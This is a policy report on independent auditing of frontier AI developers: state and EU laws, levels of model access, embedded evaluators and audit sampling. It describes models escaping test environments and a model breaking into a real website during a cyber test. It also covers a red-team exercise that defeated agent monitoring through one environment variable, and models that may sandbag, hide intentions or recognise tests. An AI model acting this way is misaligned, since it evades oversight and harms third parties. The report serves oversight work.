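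The remaining scheme is voluntary. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish application requirements and criteria for designating IVOs, and procedures for suspending them. It must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has the technical staff, and manages its conflicts of interest. Working groups will help identify standards, and their members must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency must not present its criteria as a state endorsement of any model.

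The law sets no deadline for designating the first IVO. The criteria may not exist before 2028, and an IVO's first annual report comes at least 12 months after its designation, so the public may not see a report until 2029 or later. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* nonetheless presents the law as the first such framework in the country, taking effect on 1 January.

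If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence and may help the developer, but it no longer protects the developer automatically.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. These are audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A pre-release test of a model's hacking ability probably falls outside that definition. An audit of how a developer carries out its SB 53 framework probably falls within it, even though SB 53 does not require the audit.

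To register, auditors must list their accreditations, the standards they use and the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. They must state the audit's limits in their reports, including any gaps in access, and keep supporting documents for ten years. The public can report misconduct through the registry. Auditors don't have to pass an examination, but each team must collectively have the knowledge to do the audit competently.

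Unlike other auditors, a licensed accountant or accounting firm that follows its profession's standards automatically satisfies the law's independence rules and most of its requirements for the report. If the agency finds a violation, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. This arrangement avoids duplicating the profession's own rules on independence and competence, but it leaves judgments about an AI audit to a board whose expertise is accounting.

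If a San Francisco developer hires an auditor for Illinois and the audit also covers compliance with California law, the auditor may need to register in California from 2029. AB 1405 protects audits that another statute already required before the law's "effective dates", but it does not specify whether that statute can be another state's.

California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that the 2025 version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which is a lot for a small nonprofit. Legislators could lower the fees by paying part of the cost from general funds.

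### Virginia, Congress and the European Union

Virginia's HB 797, in the General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), directs a legislative commission to study whether the state should have a framework for IVOs. The commission must consider the size of the risks, whether anyone can measure them, what other states do and what a scheme would cost. If it recommends a framework, it must also examine whether a state agency could license the organizations. The report was due by 1 November 2026. Legislators budgeted $25,000 for the work, which would pay for about three weeks of one specialist at AVERI's cost per specialist.

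US House members released a discussion draft in June 2026 that would require IVOs to hold an operating licence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026). Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on another bill. Jacobs told Irwin that it would have the government do some of the assessing while the private organizations built up their capacity. This would address the shortage more directly than a licence requirement, which does not by itself train more assessors.

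The EU's Code of Practice already asks external evaluators to have expertise in the relevant risk, skill in model evaluation and adequate information security, and to agree to protect commercial secrets. In June 2026 the European Commission invited experts to an online workshop, planned for 15 July, on how to define independence and qualifications more precisely. Applicants needed experience of evaluating systemic risks or a strong record of work on their governance. The workshop was to cover evaluators that providers engage, not the experts the Commission can appoint for its own evaluations.

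Information security deserves more attention in debates about independence. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models and later probed its infrastructure. It believes they reached no sensitive information. An assessor that holds a developer's unreleased weights or private biological test results would be a far more valuable target. SB 813 requires the agency to consider cybersecurity lapses when deciding whether to suspend an IVO.

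### Whether accreditation is premature

BSA opposed SB 813, arguing that it would create a new category of approved assessors before California had decided which AI systems needed an audit or what an audit should examine. It said a state designation would impress customers and courts even though the bill did not require minimum experience, a record of comparable work or independent validation of an applicant's methods. It also warned that companies might feel obliged to buy audits in case they were sued, making a voluntary scheme compulsory in practice. It preferred international standards, risk management programs and companies' own impact assessments.

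BSA had made a similar case against AB 1405 in 2025, when it said AI auditing lacked standards, rules of professional conduct and resources. Laura Bennett, representing the California Chamber of Commerce, agreed and told senators that a registry without clear standards would lead to uneven audits and create distrust, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025).

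Supporters replied that the bill did not require anyone to have an audit and only made auditors accountable. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, argued that new markets attract people with the necessary skills, but that it was sensible for the state to help. TechEquity Action went further, arguing that a new field cannot develop good practices without structure.

BSA's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, which could face audits, and the accounting firm EY, which could sell them. BSA welcomed the removal of the state's duty to write minimum standards, then criticized the bill for having too few standards. These positions are consistent only if international bodies will soon write suitable standards, and their progress so far gives little reason to expect that.

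The objection is stronger against designation than against registration. A state that designates an organization as an expert is judging its methods, and without agreed standards it has little basis for doing so. Registration mainly requires auditors to disclose what they do and obey rules on conflicts of interest, which they can do without a settled way to test a model for biological risk. AB 1405 also requires auditors to follow recognized standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

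The argument for waiting has also weakened since 2025, because Illinois has made audits compulsory from 2028 and developers will have to hire an auditor before California's registry opens. They could already ask each candidate for much of what AB 1405 will require, including a written procedure, the evidence behind its methods, the names of staff who recently worked for the developer, and a list of any systems the candidate built for the developer. They should also ask who would do the work, because an accounting firm may present its specialists at the first meeting and then send a team that has never tested a model.

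## Giving the assessor access to weights, internals and unsafeguarded models

The laws largely let developers decide how much access an assessor gets to the model and the company. Some dangerous skills appear only when someone removes a model's safeguards, trains it further or reads its internal activity, so an assessor without that access can run sound tests and still miss them. In September 2026, after a summer in which models broke out of test environments, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside assessors access close to an employee's, which is more than any law clearly requires.

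### What each kind of access reveals

Sending prompts to the public version of a model is a good way to check its safeguards, but it doesn't reliably show what the model can do. If the model declines a question about a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether it could answer without its safeguards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that limits on the number of queries can leave a tester with too few results to draw a conclusion. Testing the public version also means testing after the company has released the model.

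A helpful-only version of a model answers any request, even a harmful one. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside experts using one to try out their own biological scenarios. Suppose the public version of a model correctly answers 10 of 100 hard questions about growing a virus and refuses 80, while the helpful-only version correctly answers 65. A tester with only the public version would report 10%, which is a false negative because the test missed a dangerous ability the model has. An attacker who finds a jailbreak might get close to 65%, so the gap also shows how heavily the company relies on its safeguards. Some assessors can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which may reveal that it got a question wrong on purpose.

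Fine-tuning access lets assessors train the model further on examples they choose, which can bring out knowledge that ordinary prompts don't. It is especially useful for models that customers can fine-tune or download, because an attacker could do the same.

Token probabilities help with rare behavior. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one. Suppose a harmful command is five tokens long and the model gives each token, in turn, a probability of 25%. The chance that it writes the whole command is

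0.25^5 ≈ 0.001

or about one in 1,000. An assessor who can only read answers would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the command once. An assessor who can read the probabilities needs one. This only works for wording the assessor already has in mind, and a model could give the same dangerous advice in countless other words.

White-box access lets the assessor see and change what happens inside the network. Activations are the values of its units as it processes a prompt, and gradients show how a small change to the weights would change the output. With these, an assessor can push a model into behavior that no prompt produced, or look for internal patterns that accompany lying. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* recommends such access to deal with models that recognize when they are being tested. Activations give the assessor evidence that doesn't depend on what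 the model writes. Charnock and colleagues expect white-box access to give the most accurate results, but the evidence for this comes from models with downloadable weights. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried it on a closed commercial model.

Information about training data helps an assessor decide what to test. If the developer estimates that 2% of the virology papers it meant to exclude got past its filters, the assessor can write questions on those papers' subjects. The developer could also check whether the assessor's test questions appear in the data.

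Assessors learn how a company uses and guards its models from its internal documents and staff. Their access ranges from the developer's word to direct examination of live systems. OpenAI once assured METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings, and METR had to rely on that assurance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes what METR found when it attacked Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents in March 2026. Changing a single environment variable, a setting that programs read from the computer they run on, made the system misclassify agents' activity, which greatly reduced the chance that anyone would monitor it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The flaw was in the monitoring system rather than the model, so testing the model through an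 interface could not have exposed it.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Prompts and answers, including helpful-only versions, copies saved during training, and the chain of thought | System prompt, topics left out of the training data, design of the safeguards, statements about internal test results | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
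| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, responses of the safety filters | Methods behind the internal tests; settings for tools and sampling | At least 20 business days | Large gains in capability |
| AL3 (white-box) | Activations, gradients, direct testing of the safety filters | Full internal reports and transcripts, detailed breakdown of training data, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Exceptional gains, or a release that depends on the result |

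Developers have often given evaluators less than even AL1 calls for. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, about a quarter of the time in the table. With one to three weeks, evaluators can use existing benchmarks and basic prompting, but they can rarely design new tests or rerun failed ones, which makes false negatives more likely. Short deadlines can also produce false positives, because evaluators lack time to check whether an alarming result was a fluke.

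One kind of access can partly make up for a lack of another. For example, token probabilities give more precise results from fewer samples, which helps an assessor who is short of time. But a large set of internal reports is of little use to an assessor who has only four days to read it. Some problems also require a particular kind of access. If someone has planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behavior, an assessor is very unlikely to find it by prompting, even with the complete training data.

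The levels are most useful for stating what a negative result means. "We found no dangerous cyber ability" is a much weaker claim at AL1 than at AL3, and a reader can see that without knowing the contract. The paper does not estimate how many dangerous abilities each level would miss, so a regulator can't use it to judge whether moving from AL1 to AL2 would be worthwhile for a given model. Charnock and colleagues do think developers could provide AL2 today, because existing safeguards can handle most of the added security risk.

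### What the law entitles an assessor to see

No current law clearly entitles an assessor to a model's weights. Only the EU's Code of Practice clearly covers access to versions without safeguards, in a clause on monitoring after release. California and New York give outside assessors no right of access at all.

#### Article 92

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether its provider is complying with the Act, if the information the Office has already requested is insufficient. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after its panel of independent scientists issues a formal alert. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. From August 2026, the Commission sent providers formal requests for information, and an evaluation could follow if the answers are inadequate.

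The Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to evaluate the model on its behalf. It can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is an interface through which other programs use the model. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the fines for refusing. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

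Source code describes how to build and run a network, while the weights hold what it has learned. The Commission could argue that a copy of the weights, or an interface that exposes activations, is an "appropriate technical means". A provider could reply that legislators named source code and would have named weights too if they had wanted them. The Commission has a better case for requesting a version without safeguards, since it can hardly investigate a systemic risk if the model refuses the relevant questions. But a provider could argue that Article 92 covers only "the general-purpose AI model concerned", meaning the one it sells. The Commission has to set out the detailed arrangements for evaluations in further legislation, which could settle both points.

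#### The Code of Practice

The Code requires signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues write that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and they match these standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3. Evaluation teams should also receive the system prompt, training data, test sets and past results, but only as appropriate to the risk and the method.

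After release, signatories must give evaluators the model version with the fewest safeguards, along with its chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues infer that signatories must probably give evaluators the same access before release, since the security risks and costs are about the same. That is a sensible reading, but a signatory could dispute it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred current practice from public documents, so private arrangements might already go further.

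The standard for access may already be rising. In January, white-box work by outsiders on closed models was beyond the state of the art, but in November OpenAI agreed to let an outside company, Goodfire, analyze its models' internals. If several developers did the same, a signatory would find it harder to justify letting assessors only prompt a model and read its answers.

#### Illinois

From 2028, the Illinois auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on site and can limit the notes the auditor takes away.

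The access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor has to decide. The Illinois auditor decides whether the company followed the statute and its own framework, and weights would rarely help with that. If a framework promises that the company will run its biological tests on a helpful-only version before each release, the auditor needs the test logs, the release date and some proof of which version the company tested. If the logs are incomplete, the auditor could reasonably ask to rerun a sample of the tests on the helpful-only version. The auditor would have little basis for that request if the framework never mentioned such a version.

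| Rule | Who gets access | Weights | Version without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission and experts it appoints | Not named; arguable | Not named; a better argument |
| Code, before release | External evaluators of signatories | Not clearly | Probably |
| Code, after release | Independent evaluators of signatories | No | Yes |
| Illinois audit | The auditor the developer hires | Only if the audit needs them | Only if the audit needs it |

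### Theft, trade secrets and hazardous knowledge

Developers' most serious worry is the theft of weights. A thief who copies them can run the model anywhere and strip out its safeguards. Remote testing adds to the risk because the developer must issue credentials that work over the internet and trust the assessor to protect them. Lesser access can also leak information. Researchers have worked out some of a model's internal dimensions from the token probabilities it returns.

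An assessor can do white-box work without a copy of the weights. The developer can keep them on its own servers and let the assessor run approved tools on them through an interface, with temporary accounts and a log of every action. More ambitious methods would let an assessor compute on data it never sees, inside sealed hardware called a secure enclave, or obtain a mathematical proof that the developer ran a computation correctly. Charnock and colleagues doubt that these methods are efficient enough yet for very large computations. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) also treats remote access as a security problem that developers can manage with technical safeguards.

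Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an assessor in the building may overhear a conversation or learn how engineers solve a problem. Charnock, Williams and colleagues draw on safeguards from older industries. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable rooms with read-only access to a bank's systems. In American patent cases, lawyers inspect the other side's source code on a secured computer and can't take copies. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that assessors under such restrictions could pose less risk than employees, who may be able to move straight to a competitor. That seems right for a handful of vetted people, although an assessor who visits several rival developers in a year carries knowledge between them in a way that an employee does not.

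Test records can also contain hazardous information, such as details about particular pathogens or ways around a safeguard. A developer can redact details the conclusions don't depend on and restrict the rest to assessors with strong security.

Some tests are dangerous. OpenAI has described an outside cybersecurity test in which a misconfigured environment connected a model to the internet. The test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, and the model broke into the real website. Developers can cite this as a reason to be careful about whom they let test their models, but running the tests in-house doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic's own misconfigured tests led its models into the systems of three organizations.

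Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that an assessor may need to hide its test questions from the developer to keep them out of training data. Having the assessor work on the developer's computers protects the weights but exposes the questions, so such an arrangement should also prevent the developer's training teams from seeing the assessor's prompts.

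Developers also fear what an assessor might find. A court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could do the same with an AI assessor's notes. Agreements can require the assessor to warn the developer about such an order and to seek confidential treatment. But Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that voluntary access exposes companies that cooperate to embarrassment and lawsuits, while those that refuse avoid these risks. This is a strong argument for legally requiring every large developer to give access.

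### Assessors inside the company

Embedded evaluation answers several of these objections because the assessor works where the data is held, under the developer's physical security. Its supporters also want to examine risks that arise long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The danger from internal use also depends on a model's permissions and who monitors it.

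METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026 was the first exercise of this kind at a frontier developer. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

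#### The September pledges

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. On 12 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI also pledged employee-like access. Both pledges were short public statements that left the terms to later agreements. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that the scheme might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight in decisions.

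The AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on 18 September, which more than 100 people signed in a personal capacity, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five:

- The evaluators are independent of the company and control what they write.
- The company admits several organizations with different expertise and lets them disagree in public.
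- Evaluators can disclose their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the board. The company may make only time-limited redactions to protect interests such as security and privacy.
- The company does not retaliate, in court or by cutting off funds.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees for the purposes of the evaluation, including private conversations with staff.

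Under the "employee-level access" condition, an evaluator who studies monitoring would see only what a senior employee in charge of monitoring sees. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose a similar test and a useful default, under which the company grants any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it must share with the evaluator.

Anthropic was the first to follow up, with the arrangement that had placed six METR employees in its offices by October.

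#### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Access depends on what each evaluation needs and can include copies of models saved during training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers.

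| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring may follow | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
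| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's project is the largest that the agreements specify. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will examine training, evaluations and internal use, and whether people could detect the reasoning behind any subversion. Six people will work on it for four months, a total of two staff-years. That is about eight times what the EU workload estimate in the previous section assumed for one outside evaluation of one risk.

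The publication terms are better than the ones OpenAI used a year earlier. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing anything, and treated the agreement's terms as confidential. Apollo can now explain the conditions of its work and what it could not assess. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

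Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the raw chains of thought. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI also approves each staff member. Transluce can take disputes to company executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report.

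#### Less than the pledge

Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's promise. He pointed out that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a different set of commitments, the White House Accord, without mentioning that promise. He hoped the pilot would lead to fuller access. He was also skeptical of Goodfire's role, which looked to him much like contract work for OpenAI.

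The most damaging restriction may be that Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Yet the Hugging Face incident involved internal models, and the main argument for embedding evaluators is that they can examine such models before the public encounters them. If Transluce found serious deception in one, the board's committee would learn of it but the public would not. Transluce could still report that OpenAI's restrictions had affected its conclusions, which would at least give a regulator reason to ask questions.

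A pilot is a reasonable way for OpenAI to test security arrangements before widening access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow this one with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not yet agreed on the details. If OpenAI still decides every request then, and still bars results on internal models, the access will be hard to describe as employee-like.

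The AI Office will take up these questions at its online workshop in January 2027. In its call for participants, the European Commission defines embedded evaluation as "employee-like access" to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. It asks whether this access should include internal-only models, records of internal use and advance notice of new training methods, how long evaluators should stay, and who should settle disputes over scope. It also asks on what grounds a provider may redact or delay a report, and whether a regulator should grade evaluators. The AI Office will combine applicants' proposals into one document for the participants to discuss.

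## Carrying out the audit and checking the developer's claims

An assessor with access to a developer's records still has to turn them into a conclusion others can rely on. Auditors usually take a claim the developer has made about itself, work out what evidence would prove it false, and look for that evidence.

Suppose a large frontier developer states in its framework, "We test every model for dangerous capabilities before internal use." Over a year, its managers make 200 decisions to give staff a new model or version. In ten cases, staff start using the model before the tests have finished. When the audit begins, neither the auditor nor the company's leaders know about these ten cases.

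### Pinning down the claim

The auditor and the company first agree on which period, models and parts of the business the audit will cover. Brundage and colleagues recommend auditing the whole organization, because a model can cause harm without reaching customers. An audit of released products alone could not check for such harm.

The auditor also needs criteria for judging the company. In Illinois these are the statute and the company's own framework. Brundage and colleagues would add industry best practice and let auditors define their own measures, so that a company could not earn a good report by writing an undemanding framework.

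Several terms in the claim are vague. "Model" may or may not include a copy saved partway through training, and "test" could mean the full set of evaluations or an hour of automated questions. "Internal use" is the hardest to define. The Illinois General Assembly requires large developers to describe how they review risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model or use it "extensively internally", but does not define "extensively". The company could argue that 40 researchers using a model for a month does not count as extensive use. The auditor should settle such definitions before opening the logs, for the same reason that testers should set a danger level before running a test. If the company insists on a much narrower meaning than an ordinary reader would expect, the auditor should report that.

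Some developers now set out their safety arguments as numbered claims, which lets a reviewer do a claim-based assessment, giving a separate verdict on each claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes the claim that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Misalignment means goals or behavior that the developer did not intend. Anthropic supports the claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment test results.

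Each of these lines of evidence alone leads Anthropic only to "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely", provided they would not all fail for the same reason. A reviewer might therefore ask whether both the current models and their predecessors could have misled Anthropic by recognizing when they were being tested.

### Looking for evidence against it

The auditor of the invented company can break its claim into four parts and decide what would refute each.

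| Part of the claim | What would refute it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The company's list includes every model | A model in use that is missing from the list | Computing records and logs of the models staff used |
| Each model went through the tests | Missing or incomplete results | Raw test logs |
| The tests came first | Staff use dated before the final test result | Timestamps from two separate systems |
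| The tests were adequate | A much higher score when the auditor repeats a test | Saved copies of the models |

Company documents show what was supposed to happen. Suppose a manager signed a model's release form on 2 March. The usage log shows that staff started using the model on 3 March, but the test log ends on 9 March. An auditor who read only the form would miss the violation. It would also be unclear why the manager approved results that did not yet exist.

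Interviews help explain such gaps. The auditor should speak to the engineers who release models, ideally before they see the company's official answers. They may know that one team routinely skips the form or that a second release system exists. An engineer's recollection is weaker evidence than a log, but the auditor can use it to decide which log to request.

METR has tried a version of this with OpenAI and Anthropic. For METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that would have to hold for the test results to be trustworthy. The answers made METR more confident in the results. Later that year, METR used a similar checklist with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes asking the company to confirm, for example, that it had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce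 a relevant ability.

Anthropic first indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because rewarding or penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. METR's follow-up uncovered an issue the checklist had missed, but METR still depended on Anthropic to investigate itself honestly.

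METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the checklist answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview could easily miss a problem that only a few people knew about.

### How many decisions to check

Checking a release decision properly means reading the test records, so an auditor may have time for only some of the 200. If the auditor picks 25 at random, the chance of picking none of the ten violations is the number of ways to choose 25 decisions from the 190 good ones, divided by the number of ways to choose 25 from all 200:

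(190 choose 25) / (200 choose 25) ≈ 0.25

About one audit in four would therefore find nothing wrong. A larger sample helps a lot when there are ten violations, but less when there are only two.

| Decisions checked | Chance of missing all ten violations | Chance of missing both if there are only two |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25% | 77% |
| 50 | 5% | 56% |
| 100 | Under 0.1% | 25% |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, the auditor would need to check 51 decisions if ten were violations and 155 if two were. Two violations could matter more than ten if one of them involved the company's most capable model. The auditor should therefore check the highest-risk releases individually and draw a random sample from the rest. The highest-risk releases are not typical, so the auditor should not use them to estimate the overall violation rate.

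A sample of 25 decisions would contain one or two violations on average. An auditor who finds one should check more decisions before accepting that it was an isolated mistake.

If the company provides both the test log and the usage log, a short program can compare the dates for all 200 decisions, so the auditor doesn't need to sample them. Brundage and colleagues recommend automating audit procedures where feasible, and this is an easy one to start with. The auditor then has more time for judgments that a program makes less reliably, such as whether a test was thorough.

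Neither method finds a model that is missing from the company's list. If staff used an eleventh untested model that nobody recorded as a release, checking all 200 decisions would not reveal it. To find such a model, the auditor has to check whether models in the usage or computing records are on the list.

### How much confidence an audit gives

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The higher the level, the more the auditor verifies directly instead of relying on what the company provides. The last column applies the levels to the invented claim.

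| Level | What it demands | What it could support about the invented claim |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly assesses particular systems, with heavy reliance on company information | Test records for the models the company listed are in order |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on company statements, and a broader look at company-level risks | The auditor checked the list against other records and found no untested model |
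| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across the relevant systems, processes and risks | The auditor traced model use across the whole company and found no untested model |
| AAL-4 | Enough verification to rule out materially significant deception | No untested model was in use, even if the company tried to hide one |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They wanted every frontier developer to reach at least that level and the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organizationally feasible. For the invented company, AAL-4 might require accounting for all its computing power, so that a hidden model would show up as unexplained use.

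The levels measure how thoroughly the auditor checked, while a claim-based assessment records what the auditor concluded about each claim. METR's reviews rate claims on whether the company presented enough information, whether its reasoning was sound, and whether METR agrees. The two approaches work well together because an auditor may check some claims more thoroughly than others. For example, it might check the testing claim at AAL-2 but have to accept the company's word on the security of its weights. A single level for the whole audit would either overstate the check on security or understate the check on testing.

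### What an Illinois audit report must contain

The Illinois report has seven required parts:

- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act on frameworks
- any material deviations, the explanation and rationale for them, and any recommendations for improving compliance
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has given senior staff the authority to carry out its commitments
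- a list of the people who worked on the audit
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts its staff have
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

Suppose the invented company's auditor finds the ten early releases and traces them to software that lets any team leader switch a model on without a test result. The auditor should list the releases as deviations, if it considers them material, and cover the software in its assessment of internal controls. It could recommend a lock that keeps staff from using a model until its test results are in. The software is arguably the more important finding, because it would allow more violations the following year even if the ten were honest mistakes.

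The law does not require the auditor to state a level of confidence. An auditor who checked 25 decisions and found no violations would have to describe the sample under methods, but could report substantial compliance without mentioning the one-in-four chance of missing ten violations. A careful auditor would put that limitation next to the conclusion.

#### What "substantially complied" can mean

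The Act does not define the phrase, which could be read as a proportion. The company followed its rule in 190 of 200 cases, or 95%, but the Act sets no passing percentage, and the ten exceptions could include the model most likely to be dangerous.

The company's rule can also be read in light of its purpose, which is to find dangers before staff rely on a model. In other areas of law, American courts often accept substantial compliance when someone has achieved the essential purpose of a requirement despite a technical lapse. If the tests finished a day late and only two people had used the model, the company arguably achieved most of its rule's purpose. If hundreds of employees had used it for six weeks, with access to internal systems, the company did not, even if the tests later found nothing alarming.

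Two competent auditors could therefore disagree about the same ten violations. Financial auditors face a similar problem when they judge whether an error is "material", meaning large enough to influence someone relying on the accounts, but they have decades of standards and cases to guide them, which AI auditors lack. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

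Until standards exist, the auditor can write down the criteria before starting and include them in the methods section. For example, the auditor might rule out a finding of substantial compliance if the developer released any top-tier model untested, or if more than 2% of all releases were untested. Another auditor might choose different limits, but readers could see those limits and object. Brundage and colleagues propose a more lasting solution, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. They base it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies.

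The ten violations could also expose the company to a separate charge, because Illinois prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about compliance with their frameworks. If the company had publicly announced that it tested every model before internal use, the audit would show that the announcement was false. The company could defend itself by showing that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. This gives leadership a reason to check such claims before publishing them.

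### What outside reviews have found

No one has yet completed an Illinois audit, but METR has published several reviews of companies' safety arguments since 2025. These reviews are the best available evidence of what happens when outsiders test a developer's claims. Most concern Anthropic, which invited them, so they may not show how a reluctant company would behave.

METR's October 2025 review covered Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that help to cause a later catastrophe. METR read an unredacted version of the company's report and agreed with the conclusion. Its main disagreement was that the model could be misaligned without revealing this in its written reasoning. METR's earlier draft listed six significant and 17 minor issues, while the published review listed three and nine. In the meantime, Anthropic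 had improved the report by addressing many of METR's points.

In March 2026, METR (2026) similarly agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. It also found some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, and worried that the model might have recognized those tests as tests.

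METR's next review, in May, was its most critical. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "<50% chance", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

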